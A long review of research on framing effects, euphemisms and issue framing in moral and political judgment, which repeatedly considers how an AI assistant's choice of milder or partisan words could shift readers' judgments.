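Moral philosophers have taken these effects seriously because many of their arguments rest on what people find obviously right or wrong in a particular case. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In 1996, the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill described such dilemmas in terms of either saving or killing, and more people agreed to act when they read about saving. Much as in the disease problem, a description that mentions only the five people saved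 or only the one killed leaves readers to work out the other outcome.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The experiments described moral choices in either positive or negative terms. The average effect size (d) was 0.50 when different people read the two versions. But small studies tended to report larger effects, and suspiciously many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate dropped to 0.22 after a correction that filled in 93 presumably missing results.

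Which figure to believe depends on the scenario. Of the 243 effect sizes in one of the comparisons, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it. For these, 0.22 is probably too low, because Many Labs found 0.60 with no selective reporting. The correction assumes that small studies report larger effects because weak results are missing, but small studies can differ from large ones in other ways. Only 36 effect sizes came from other moral dilemmas, and no study on the scale of Many Labs supports them, so the lower figure may well be closer to the truth for those.

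Most of these results can also only loosely be called moral judgments. In the disease problem, people say which programme they would favour, and someone can favour a programme without thinking the alternative is wrong.

Training in ethics doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers a trolley problem and a version of the disease problem. The wording and order of the cases influenced philosophers at least as much as they influenced other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering, and the researchers encouraged them to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". This didn't reduce the effects. So an assistant may not help users much by merely advising them to think carefully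 about how it has described something.

### How often the wording changes a verdict

A difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would have answered differently under the other wording. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimated that about 80% of the moral intuitions in such experiments stay the same under either wording, and concluded that moral intuitions are fairly reliable. The estimate assumes that if the share of people who give a verdict differs by about 20 percentage points between the two wordings, then the wording changed about 20% of the verdicts.

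McDonald and colleagues object that this inference is invalid. Suppose 60% of people approve of diverting the trolley when they read about saving and 40% when they read about killing. The wording must then affect at least 20% of people, but it could affect many more if some react in the opposite direction. In the extreme case, 60% approve only of the "saving" version and the other 40% approve only of the "killing" version, so the wording determines everyone's verdict even though the gap is still 20 points. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore the highest possible share of stable verdicts, not an estimate of the actual share.

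The extreme case is far-fetched because a large minority would have to like an option better when the wording makes it sound worse. But some people probably do react that way, so the true share of stable verdicts is likely somewhat below 80%.

Showing the same people both wordings avoids the problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results give further reason to doubt that some moral judgments are reliable. With this design, however, people who notice that they have seen a case before may repeat their earlier answer to be consistent, and people who answer carelessly will sometimes change their answer for no reason.

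### Whether moral intuitions are unreliable

Moral intuitionists hold that we can be justified in some moral judgments without inferring them from anything else. Many versions of the view require the process that produces these judgments to be reliable, or mostly correct. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, argues that framing effects undermine this claim to reliability. If someone approves of an act under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one verdict is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

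This gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of people reverse their verdict, each of them is wrong under at least one of the two wordings, so at least 10% of all the verdicts are wrong. The real rate could be much higher, because people can also be wrong under both wordings.

Whether 10% is too much depends on the stakes. An intuitionist can say that a process that is correct up to nine times in ten is good enough for hypothetical trolley cases. McDonald and colleagues reply that moral mistakes can end friendships and deepen political divisions, and that even a modest error rate is then a reason to look for independent support. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when the verdict stays the same. This matters for milder vocabulary too, because a reader who still thinks torture is wrong, but now only somewhat wrong,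 may be less willing to punish anyone for it.

Intuitionists also reply that the two descriptions aren't equivalent, because they convey different information. If so, people who answer them differently may not have made a mistake. McDonald and colleagues accept that this could be true of some experiments and say it would have to be settled case by case. This reply is more interesting for judging AI assistants, because what a description conveys depends on who is speaking and why.

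### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A glass with water up to the middle is both half full and half empty, but people tend to say "half empty" when the glass used to be full. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that framing effects are irrational only if the wordings are equivalent in information as well as logically, which means that listeners can't infer anything relevant to their decision from the speaker's choice between them.

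Their later chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describes experiments on speakers and listeners. Participants rolled a die with either one black side and five white ones or the reverse, and then described six rolls. When three of the six rolls came up black, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more than expected.

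A listener who hasn't seen the die can work backwards using Bayes' rule:

odds after hearing the words = odds before × P(words | one black side) / P(words | five black sides)

If both dice are equally likely at the start, a listener who hears "black three out of six times" should put the odds at 0.83 to 0.36, a 70% chance that the die has one black side. A listener who hears the same result reported as white should put them at 0.17 to 0.64, a 21% chance. A sensible listener therefore draws different conclusions from two logically equivalent reports.

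Real listeners seem to do something similar without noticing. Sher and McKenzie set out a full glass and an empty one, then asked participants to pour water from one to the other and hand over "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those who heard "half-empty" more often chose the glass that had started out full, and most had no idea what the experiment was testing.

Speakers also reveal their opinions through the wording they choose. Participants who read about an excellent research team were much more likely to report its success rate than those who read about an incompetent team with the same record. The second group tended to report the failure rate. A favourable description therefore works as a kind of recommendation, and a patient who hears about a treatment's "mortality rate" can reasonably suspect that it is more dangerous than most.

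The case is weaker for the disease problem. Among people who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Listeners can therefore infer something about a speaker's preference from the wording, but Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether this is enough to explain the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are also hard for this account to explain. Philosophers in an experiment presumably know that researchers choose wordings to compare them, not to recommend a programme, yet the wording still affected their answers.

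The main alternative to the inference account is the association account, according to which "lean" simply brings nicer things to mind than "fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the association account as a common explanation, but note evidence for the inference account in several classic and real-world cases. Both explanations could be true of the same reader.

### An assistant that always uses the milder word

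If readers treat word choice as evidence, an assistant that always uses the milder word will mislead them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the interrogations people ask about were relatively mild and half were severe, and that a human reporter uses a mild term for 80% of the mild ones and 30% of the severe ones. Someone who reads the mild term can infer a 73% chance that the interrogation was mild (odds of 0.8 to 0.3), compared with a 22% chance after a harsh term (odds of 0.2 to 0.7).

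Now suppose an assistant always uses the mild term. The probability of the mild term is 1 whether the interrogation was mild or severe, so the odds don't change and the right conclusion is still 50%. A reader who treats the assistant like the human reporter will instead conclude 73% every time.

The error is largest for severe interrogations. Readers of the human reporter would, on average, give a severe interrogation a 37% chance of being mild and a mild one a 63% chance. Readers of the assistant would give both a 73% chance, an increase of 36 points for severe interrogations and 10 for mild ones. They can no longer tell the two apart by the wording.

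Readers who learned that the assistant always writes the mild term could correct for this by ignoring its choice of term. They would no longer be misled, but they would still lose the information they would have gotten from a human reporter's wording.

A reader could in principle recognize the habit quickly. The human reporter in the example uses the mild term in 55% of cases, so each mild term multiplies the odds of a fixed habit over human-like judgment by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. A reader who starts by giving the habit a 5% chance would reach about 51% after five mild terms in a row and 95% after ten.

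People can adapt when the situation makes it easy. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, paired 146 students. One student in each pair chose a description, and the other guessed what lay behind it. When the partners scored points together, the speakers' descriptions were informative and the listeners used them. Once the speaker scored only if the listener guessed wrong, the descriptions stopped being informative and the listeners stopped drawing systematic conclusions from them. This took only 16 rounds, although 73 pairs are too few to rule out a small remaining effect.

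Users of an assistant have a harder task than the students, who saw the correct answer after every round and had an obvious reason to be suspicious. Someone who asks about an interrogation in March and a deportation in June will rarely find out how severe either was, and won't see the harsher word the assistant avoided. They may also assume that an assistant with no obvious stake in the matter has chosen its words to fit the facts. Real assistants are also less consistent than the one in the example. They soften slurs far more reliably than political labels, and they sometimes repeat the user's own term, so users may have no simple pattern to learn.

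The inference and association accounts also make different predictions about experienced users. If readers infer something from the choice of word, the effect should shrink as they learn that the assistant would have written the same word anyway. If the milder word has more pleasant associations, knowing this shouldn't make much difference. Researchers could test this by telling half their participants that a program always inserts the milder term and comparing how far the term shifts each group's judgments.

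## Experiments that swap a loaded term for a milder one

Experiments that swap a loaded term for a milder one most closely resemble the choice an assistant makes when it writes "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture". Their results depend heavily on the subject. People judge torture, bribery and dismissals less harshly when they read a euphemism for them, but replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants" barely changes opinions on immigration policy.

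### Milder names for harmful acts

Walker and colleagues ran four studies with 1,906 people in the United States. Participants read statements about what fictional people had done, worded with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. For example, one person practised "enhanced interrogation" or "torture", and another worked at a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse". *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes what each study measured.

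In studies 1 and 2, participants rated how much they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was, strictly speaking, a lie. They approved of the actions more when they read the agreeable term, and they considered both versions largely truthful and easy to distinguish from lies.

Participants in Study 3 rated the speaker's trustworthiness and moral character, and how much criticism the speaker deserved. They thought much better of speakers who used either kind of term than of liars. Users are therefore unlikely to complain about an assistant's euphemisms, even if the euphemisms sway them.

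Study 4 tested whether ambiguity explains the effect. The choice of term made less difference to participants who also read factual details about the event, though it still made some. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from readers filling in missing facts. For example, someone who reads that Emily works at a meat processing plant may picture her packing sausages, and some such plants do only that.

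However, missing facts can't fully explain why milder terms soften people's judgments. *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* reports experiments on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants in total. People who read a euphemism thought the offence was less serious than people who read the direct term, and were less keen to punish the offender. These effects shrank but did not disappear when the researchers openly led participants to reinterpret the euphemism as the direct term. Participants who know a payment was a bribe have few facts left to guess, although they may still take the euphemism as a hint that the bribe was minor.

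Adding the plain term in brackets after a euphemism would probably help readers only partly. An assistant would do better to start with the plain term.

Participants in Walker and colleagues' studies knew nothing about the speakers, but Walker has pointed out that people can often allow for a speaker's biases in real life. This limits how far the findings apply to politicians, whose sympathies are well known. It matters less for assistants, since most users don't know which words an assistant tends to prefer.

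### How much of the effect comes from the word itself

Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *‘Let’s call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, published the full wording of their scenarios, so it is possible to check what else changed along with the euphemism. They recruited 680 people through a French website for online work. Half read about six unethical business practices and half about six ethical ones, in either plain or euphemistic terms. Participants rated each practice from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it. These are the results for the unethical practices:

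| Plain version | Euphemistic version | Average rating, plain and euphemistic | Would sign against it, plain and euphemistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "polluted the river" | "discharged effluents in the river" | 1.18 and 1.08 | 84% and 84% |
| spread "sewage sludge" on farmland | spread "biosolids" on farmland | 2.35 and 3.18 | 48% and 35% |
| paid officials a "bribe" | paid officials a "soft commission" | 1.56 and 2.00 | 53% and 50% |
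| "fired several employees" | invited them to continue their careers "in more promising sectors" | 3.52 and 4.71 | 11% and 6% |
| used a supplier that "employs young children" | used a supplier that hires "young employees under the legal working age" | 1.18 and 1.76 | 80% and 65% |
| used "moral harassment" to make staff resign without compensation | "had to highly increase several professional constraints", which led to "voluntary termination" | 1.11 and 3.00 | 81% and 28% |

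On average, the euphemistic versions raised the ratings by 0.8 points. But some of them also changed the facts. The plain version of the last scenario says that the company harassed people on purpose to avoid paying them. The euphemistic version leaves out the harassment and the motive, and adds that the company "had to" act. In another pair, "young employees under the legal working age" could be fifteen, which is too old for "young children." Readers may judge these versions more leniently because the facts are different.

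The average increase was only 0.4 points in the first three scenarios, which change little more than a term, compared with 1.2 in the other three. Farrow and colleagues also estimated the effects with a regression whose coefficients are roughly comparable to Cohen's d. The coefficients were 0.42 for the bribe, 0.49 for the sludge and −0.35 for the river. The negative coefficient means people judged "discharged effluents" slightly more harshly than "polluted", perhaps because discharging sounds deliberate. The sludge result may partly reflect confusion, because many people don't know what biosolids are.

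The comparison of "bribe" with "soft commission" is the cleanest of these. Both versions mention €200,000, a contract worth €5 million and the officials who would award it, so readers of "soft commission" almost certainly understood what had happened. They still rated it 0.44 points less unethical than readers of "bribe" did. However, 50% of them were willing to sign a petition against it, compared with 53% of those who read "bribe", and the difference was not statistically significant.

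Flattering descriptions of ethical practices also worked, raising ratings by about 0.45 points on average. But here too, some versions added facts, such as a claim that the company went "beyond regulations".

Farrow and colleagues expected euphemisms to fail with people who consider companies hypocritical, but for the unethical practices, these people responded to the euphemisms about as much as everyone else did. The scenarios described the companies in the third person, and participants had no reason to think the companies had written them, so they could distrust a company and still trust the narrator. The result is therefore weak evidence against the inference account of framing effects, under which suspicious readers should give a company's choice of words less weight. An assistant's users are often in the same position as these participants, because they read about a government or business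 in words that it did not choose.

### Euphemism and moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the best-known explanation of why euphemisms for wrongdoing are dangerous. Most people have moral standards and would feel guilty if they broke them. Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid this guilt without giving up their standards, such as blaming the victim, saying they were following orders, or giving the act a harmless name.

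A manager who believes that bribery is wrong may still approve a "facilitating payment". Farrow and colleagues cite a suggestion by Kreps and Monin (2011) that people have a rough template of a moral violation and apply their moral standards when a situation resembles it. The word "bribe" matches the template, while "facilitating payment" sounds like an ordinary business expense, so the manager approves it without considering whether it is bribery.

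Bandura's account is mainly about people's own conduct, whereas participants in the experiments above judged someone else's. The results still fit the account, since observers who don't recognise a violation should be more lenient too. But they also fit the simpler explanation that milder words have more pleasant associations.

In a 2016 experiment by Rittenburg and colleagues, which Farrow and colleagues summarise, participants read about business decisions in plain or euphemistic terms. Those who read euphemisms were more likely to call the action appropriate and to say that they would take it themselves. These are only stated intentions, and no experiment covered here has shown that a euphemism led anyone to do something harmful. Farrow and colleagues also mention a case study of the sexual abuse scandal at Penn State University, in which euphemistic language impaired ethical decisions.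 Supervisors can interpret vague reports of wrongdoing in the offender's favour, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

If Bandura is right, an assistant's euphemisms would do the most harm when users write about their own decisions. A manager who asks for help announcing dismissals and gets a draft about "new career opportunities" may find it easier to go through with the dismissals.

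### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The largest effects in this literature come from American surveys about public spending. In 1968, 61% of Americans wanted the government to do more for "the poor", but 32% wanted it to do more for "people on welfare". In the 1985 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 65% said that the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", and 19% said the same of "welfare". Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* compared such surveys and found an average gap of 39 percentage points. The 1985 gap is about 0.96 in Cohen's h, nearly as large as the 1.05 in the original disease problem.

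Smith tested two explanations. The first was that "welfare" is a code word for race. If so, people's racial attitudes should correlate more strongly with their support for welfare spending than with their support for spending on the poor, but the two correlations were almost the same. The second was that "welfare" makes people think of waste. People who found their own taxes too high tended to oppose increases in welfare spending but were, if anything, slightly more in favour of spending on the poor. Smith concluded that "welfare" brings to mind waste and bureaucracy, and that "the poor" evokes them much less or not at all.

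The political scientists Gregory Huber and Celia Paris raise a more basic objection in *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments*. Respondents take "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" to mean different programmes, although the usual interpretation assumes they mean the same ones. Someone who thinks of cash payments when asked about welfare, and of food banks and shelters when asked about assistance to the poor, can consistently want less of the first and more of the second. The gap would then show that people prefer some programmes to others, and would be weak evidence that the word itself changes their opinions.

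Di Carlo argues in *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* that welfare and assistance to the poor are the same thing. Di Carlo thinks more people might acknowledge this if they knew that most of the money in the main welfare programme pays for things like child care and job training. This may be right about the budget, but Huber and Paris's objection is about what respondents believe. If anything, Di Carlo's point supports their objection, because it implies that many respondents don't know what "welfare" pays for.

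A more recent test suggests that the word "welfare" alone has little effect. In June 2024, YouGov asked 1,110 Americans whether various groups, such as students and unemployed people, received too much or too little help from the government. According to YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024), half read about "government welfare" and half about "government assistance". YouGov's *Majorities of Republicans say immigrants and refugees receive too much government welfare* reports no significant difference between the two halves. With about 555 people in each half, the survey could have missed a gap of a few points, but not one of 39 points.

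Both of YouGov's versions named the same recipients, whereas the older surveys replaced "welfare" with a phrase that mentioned the poor. Much of the gap in those surveys may therefore come from mentioning poor people rather than from avoiding "welfare". "Welfare" may also have become less unpopular since the 1980s. The favourable wording still gets a majority. In a poll by AP-NORC (2025), a research centre linked to the Associated Press, 54% said that the government spends too little on "assistance for those in need".

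### Labels for immigrants

Swapping "illegal" for "undocumented" comes closer to changing only the word. Merolla and colleagues tested both terms, along with "unauthorized", in a survey of 2,188 Americans in November 2007. Respondents gave their views on legalisation, legal status for immigrants who finish school and go on to college or the military, and citizenship for children born in the country. The label made no significant difference on any of the three questions, and opposition to legalisation was slightly lower among people who read "illegal". Policy wordings in the same survey, such as "amnesty", did change opinion.

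The researchers then looked for effects within groups, such as Latinos and people who cared a lot about immigration. They found a notable pattern only when they grouped people by their family's history of immigration. People who had immigrated themselves were about 10 percentage points more likely to take the most permissive position on the schooling proposal when they read "illegal" than when they read "undocumented". Merolla and colleagues interpret this as a reaction against a hostile word. That is plausible, but they examined five characteristics and three policies, and some differences will appear by chance in that many comparisons.

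The results were similar 16 years later. YouGov found that 20% of Americans had a favourable opinion of "illegal immigrants" and 13% had a favourable opinion of "undocumented immigrants". Critics of the word "illegal" would predict the opposite. Sympathetic people may have answered more positively to protest against the word "illegal", or people may have been less sure what "undocumented" meant.

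To reduce any pressure to give a particular answer, YouGov also ran a list experiment, which asked people how many of six groups they viewed favourably but not which ones. Five groups were the same for everyone, and the sixth was "immigrants", "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented immigrants", so a difference between the average counts shows a difference in opinion about the sixth group. The average was 2.25 with "illegal immigrants" and 2.27 with "undocumented immigrants", a gap of 2 percentage points in favourability that was not significant. With around 500 people per list, the test could easily have missed a gap of several points, but there is no sign of a large one.

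In the five-label experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, participants did report colder feelings towards "illegal immigrants" than towards "undocumented immigrants". But they were told that the questions were about their thoughts on "the term", which drew attention to the label, and they rated their feelings, not a policy. People may well dislike the sound of "illegal immigrants" and still hold the same opinion on legalisation whichever label they read. This would explain most of the results, though readers of newspapers that dropped "illegal immigrant" later became slightly less supportive of restrictive policies.

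Merolla and colleagues offer two explanations for their null result. First, Americans already had a concrete image of the people being described, from the news and from daily life, so a different label gave them little reason to reconsider their views. Second, "undocumented" was still rare in the news in 2007, so many people may have had no particular associations with it.

### Terms that divide the parties

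Wording can also affect one political side even when the average effect is near zero. In an experiment reported in 2011, the psychologist Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues asked 2,267 Americans whether "global warming" or "climate change" was real. Among Republicans, 44% said global warming was real and 60% said climate change was. Among Democrats, the figure was about 87% with either term.

Republicans were more willing to acknowledge the problem when it was called "climate change" than when it was called "global warming", even though "climate change" is usually considered the milder term. Milder wording therefore doesn't always make people take an issue less seriously. The two terms also differ in content, since an unusually cold winter looks like evidence against warming but not against change.

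Activists and some newspapers have since moved in the other direction, writing "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". In a 2024 paper, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested these terms with more than 5,000 Americans. Neither term raised concern more than "climate change" or "global warming" did. A harsher word seems to have little effect when people already know what it refers to.

*The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) compared partisan descriptions, such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security", with a neutral account of the same change, which mentioned relaxed identification rules and more postal voting. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the events when each read their own side's description. They also considered a speaker who used their side's terms more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than one who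 used neutral terms, and they distrusted speakers who used the other side's terms.

This gives companies that train assistants on users' ratings a reason to let the assistants repeat each user's terms, which could divide opinion further.

### Single words and whole concepts

Research on metaphor also suggests that changing a few words usually has a small effect on political attitudes. A meta-analysis pooled 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants, that compared political messages with and without metaphors. In 55 of the experiments, the researchers changed individual expressions, for example by describing politics with words like "battle" and "attack", and the average effect size (d) was 0.04. In the other 36, the whole message was built on a metaphorical idea, as in a news report that treats an election as a contest of strategies, and the average effect size was 0.22.

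The contrast was sharper for attitudes, where individual expressions had an effect of 0.03 and whole concepts 0.20. For beliefs about facts, such as who is to blame for a problem, even individual expressions had an effect of 0.27. That estimate comes from only 16 studies and is imprecise, but it fits what Walker and colleagues found about details. Words may influence what people think happened more than how they evaluate something they already understand.

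These figures are only a rough guide to the effects of euphemisms, because "battle" isn't milder or harsher than a literal term in the way that "torture" is harsher than "enhanced interrogation". A report about campaign strategy also differs from one about policy in content, not just metaphor, so part of the 0.22 reflects a change of emphasis.

### When a word matters most

The main results look less contradictory next to the baselines that the researchers used:

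| Study | Milder term | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | "enhanced interrogation" and others | Disagreeable terms such as "torture" | More approval, but less of a difference when readers had details |
| *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* | Euphemisms for bribery and fraud | Direct terms | Less serious, less wish to punish |
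| Farrow and colleagues | "soft commission" | "bribe" | 0.44 points less unethical, out of 7 |
| Smith | "the poor" | "welfare" | 39 points more support on average |
| YouGov, 2024 | "assistance" | "welfare", for the same recipients | No significant difference |
| Merolla and colleagues | "undocumented" or "unauthorized" | "illegal" | No significant difference on three policies |
| YouGov, list experiment | "undocumented" | "illegal" | 2 points, not significant |
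| Schuldt and colleagues | "climate change" | "global warming" | 16 points more belief among Republicans, none among Democrats |

Words seem to have the most influence when readers depend on them to work out what happened. "Enhanced interrogation" could refer to many things, some much worse than others, so a reader who has only that phrase has to guess. Most Americans, however, have already heard a great deal about the people the term "undocumented immigrants" refers to. Walker and colleagues' fourth study supports this explanation most directly because it deliberately varied the amount of detail. The comparison between torture and immigration is weaker evidence because those experiments also asked participants different questions.

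Ambiguity and lack of knowledge are hard to separate because a detailed description reduces both. In the bribery results, "soft commission" still made some difference when the amount, the contract and the recipients were all stated, so a small effect requires neither ambiguity nor lack of knowledge.

Less evidence supports the idea that words matter more to people with weak opinions. Someone who has thought about immigration for years might plausibly ignore a label, and Merolla and colleagues cite earlier research to this effect. In their own survey, however, immigrants reacted most to the label, and reacted against it, although they presumably had strong views. Democrats may have been indifferent to the term "global warming" because their opinions were firm, but 87% of them already agreed, so a better word could have added little support.

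If this is right, an assistant's word choices matter less for the most disputed terms than for summaries of obscure events, such as a police operation abroad or a company's treatment of its suppliers, when the user will read nothing else about them. Wording audits should therefore cover such events as well as familiar labels.

### Whether euphemisms wear out

Many euphemisms lose their mildness once they become the usual word. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this the euphemism treadmill. A new term at first lacks the unpleasant associations of the old one, but it refers to the same thing, and people's attitudes towards that thing gradually attach to the new term too. Speakers who want to sound polite then need another word.

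A mild term can itself become loaded, as "welfare" seems to have done. Smith checked nine dictionaries and found that the word had referred to aid for the disadvantaged only since 1904, and that its use for relief payments was not recognised until the mid-1960s. None of the dictionaries mentioned a negative connotation, yet by 1968 "people on welfare" drew much less support than "the poor". "Special needs" may have become more negative than the term it was meant to soften. Farrow and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Gernsbacher and colleagues in which people viewed disabled individuals more negatively when the text said they had "special needs" than when it said they had a disability.

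An assistant that uses milder words could speed up this process. If it used the same euphemism in millions of answers, the euphemism would soon become the ordinary word and would no longer tell readers anything about a writer's sympathies. Its effect on their judgments might then fade on its own. Farrow and colleagues measured judgments only once and say that they could not study how long a euphemism stays effective, so it is unknown how quickly the effect would fade.

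The euphemism treadmill also depends on people knowing what a word refers to. "Special needs" took on negative connotations because people knew whom it described. "Soft commission" could stay mild for much longer if most readers never find out what the money was for. Vague terms for obscure acts may therefore stay mild the longest, and they probably also have the largest effects to begin with.

"Undocumented" made no difference even in 2007, when Merolla and colleagues ran their experiment. The word was still rare in the news and had hardly had time to lose its effect, so its null results are probably not another case of a euphemism that once worked and then stopped working.

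## Experiments on issue framing and competing frames

An assistant can introduce a protest as an exercise of free speech or as a threat to public safety while keeping every label the same. Swapping "illegal" for "undocumented" barely changed opinions on immigration policy, but this kind of issue framing often changes political opinions, at least when people see only one side.

### The Klan rally experiment

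Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) reported the classic experiment of this kind in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*. Each participant watched one of two local television reports about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group. One report treated the rally as a free speech issue, and the other treated it as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech report expressed more tolerance for the Klan's activities.

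Two television reports can differ in many ways besides their frame, such as the pictures and the people interviewed. A second experiment presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service, and the results were the same. This makes the footage a less likely explanation for the first result.

Neither experiment is described as including a neutral report, so the results don't show which of the two frames did the work.

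The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a rally. When the question opened with a phrase about the importance of free speech, 85% said they would allow it, compared with 45% when it opened with one about the risk of violence. Some of that gap may come from people taking the opening words as a hint about the answer the interviewer wanted.

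### How a frame differs from an argument

Most people who think about a Klan rally already care about both free speech and public order. On the usual account, a frame doesn't teach them anything new about either. It changes how much weight each consideration gets in their overall judgment. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman express this with a formula that psychologists use for attitudes in general:

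attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad the thing looks in one respect, each w is the weight of that respect, and the weights add up to 1. Someone who rates the rally +3 for free speech and −3 for public order, and weights them equally, has an attitude of 0. A free speech frame that raises the weight of free speech to 0.6 changes the attitude to 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3, or +0.6. A public order frame of the same strength changes it to −0.6.

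An argument changes one of the v's. If the same person learns that the police can easily keep the Klan and its opponents apart, the rating for public order might rise from −3 to −1. With equal weights, the attitude becomes 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, or +1.0. The person can check the claim about the police and reject it if it is false. The free speech frame contains no such claim, so the person has little to check.

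Nelson and colleagues tested the account against a simpler one, in which a frame works by making some ideas easier to bring to mind. The frames changed how important people considered public order, and this seemed to explain the difference in tolerance. They didn't change how easily ideas about free speech came to mind relative to ideas about public order.

That is decent but not conclusive evidence for the weighting account. The researchers randomly assigned the news report but not how important each participant considered public order, so someone who had already decided against the rally might have called public order important to justify the decision.

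If the account is right, an assistant can't neutralise a frame just by mentioning the other consideration. A user may think of both free speech and public order and still treat the matter as mainly about whichever one the answer put first.

Real texts rarely change only how much weight readers give each consideration. A report that stresses public order will usually also inform readers of some incident or warning. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argued in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. If so, experiments on issue framing partly measure the effect of information. For AI assistants, the main concern would then be which facts they include rather than which considerations they stress.

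### The average across 138 experiments

Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but almost no effect on behaviour. The effects were only small in the more realistic studies, where people encountered competing frames.

"Medium-sized" suggests a Cohen's d of around 0.5, but the typical effect in this literature is smaller. *Effect sizes in political science*, a later compilation of 33 meta-analyses, lists 408 separate effects from Amsalem and Zoizner's data as correlations. These are the quartiles, with the approximate equivalents in d:

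| Position among the 408 effects | Correlation r | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of effects are below | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Half are below | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Three-quarters are below | 0.24 | 0.49 |

About half of the effects have a d between 0.12 and 0.49. The median covers outcomes and designs for which Amsalem and Zoizner found little effect, so it doesn't contradict their estimate for attitudes. A few very large effects could also pull a mean well above the median.

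The compilation also removed minus signs, so a frame that backfired counts the same as one that worked. This makes the median somewhat too high but can't account for most of its size. The 408 effects have about 500 observations each on average, and with samples of that size, frames with no effect would still produce a median of about 0.03 by chance.

The typical framing effect, a correlation of 0.13, is ordinary for political research. The median is 0.14 across all 6,726 effects in the compilation, 0.16 in a meta-analysis of fact-checking and 0.05 in the one on political metaphors. The compilation suggests treating correlations of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 as small, medium and large in political science, which would make the typical framing effect nearly medium. An assistant's choice of emphasis could therefore matter about as much as many other influences that political scientists study, but less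 than the rally experiments suggest.

### Publication bias

The published average could still be too high. Amsalem and Zoizner's methods literature includes two standard checks for this. One is trim and fill, which estimates the small-study results that seem to be missing and includes them in the average. A similar correction more than halved McDonald and colleagues' estimate for moral dilemmas.

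The other check, the p-curve, looks only at statistically significant results. If an effect is real, most of the p-values should be far below the usual threshold of 0.05. If researchers tried several analyses and published whichever gave a significant result, many will fall just under it. A p-curve with mostly very low values shows that at least some of the effects are real, but not that their average size is right, since studies that found nothing may be unpublished.

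There is good reason to suspect that the reported effects are somewhat exaggerated. *Effect sizes in political science* found that smaller samples tended to produce larger effects across the 33 meta-analyses (a correlation of −0.31). The median sample was 303, and fewer than 10% of the results came from samples large enough to detect a small effect reliably. These figures describe political research as a whole, and framing experiments may be better or worse.

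If researchers split 303 people into two groups, a rough calculation gives them an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.32 or more. A typical framing effect of 0.26 will often not reach significance in a study of that size, and when it does reach significance, the estimate will tend to be too large. Coppock repeated the handgun experiment with twice as many people and found a smaller effect, which fits this pattern.

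Real but somewhat exaggerated is probably the best summary, and some frames, like those in Doherty and colleagues' Cook County study, do nothing.

### Why behaviour changes less than attitudes

Attitudes are only one influence on what people do. Someone who comes to favour a policy slightly more may still not campaign for it, because they lack the time or expect friends to disapprove. The studies of food descriptions and the "soft commission" experiment showed the same gap between attitudes and behaviour.

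Simple arithmetic also predicts a small effect on behaviour. Suppose that a frame shifts an attitude by d = 0.26, that the attitude correlates at 0.3 with some action, and that the frame affects the action only through the attitude. The frame then shifts people's inclination to act by 0.26 × 0.3, or about 0.08 standard deviations. If 10% of people would have acted without the frame, it raises that share to about 11.5%. An experiment would need roughly 7,000 people in each group to detect this increase reliably.

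The negligible average effect doesn't prove that framing never affects behaviour. A change of 1.5 percentage points would be too small for most experiments to detect but could still decide a close referendum. However, the experiments offer little direct evidence that an assistant's framing changes how people vote, and much better evidence that framing changes people's stated opinions.

### What happens when frames compete

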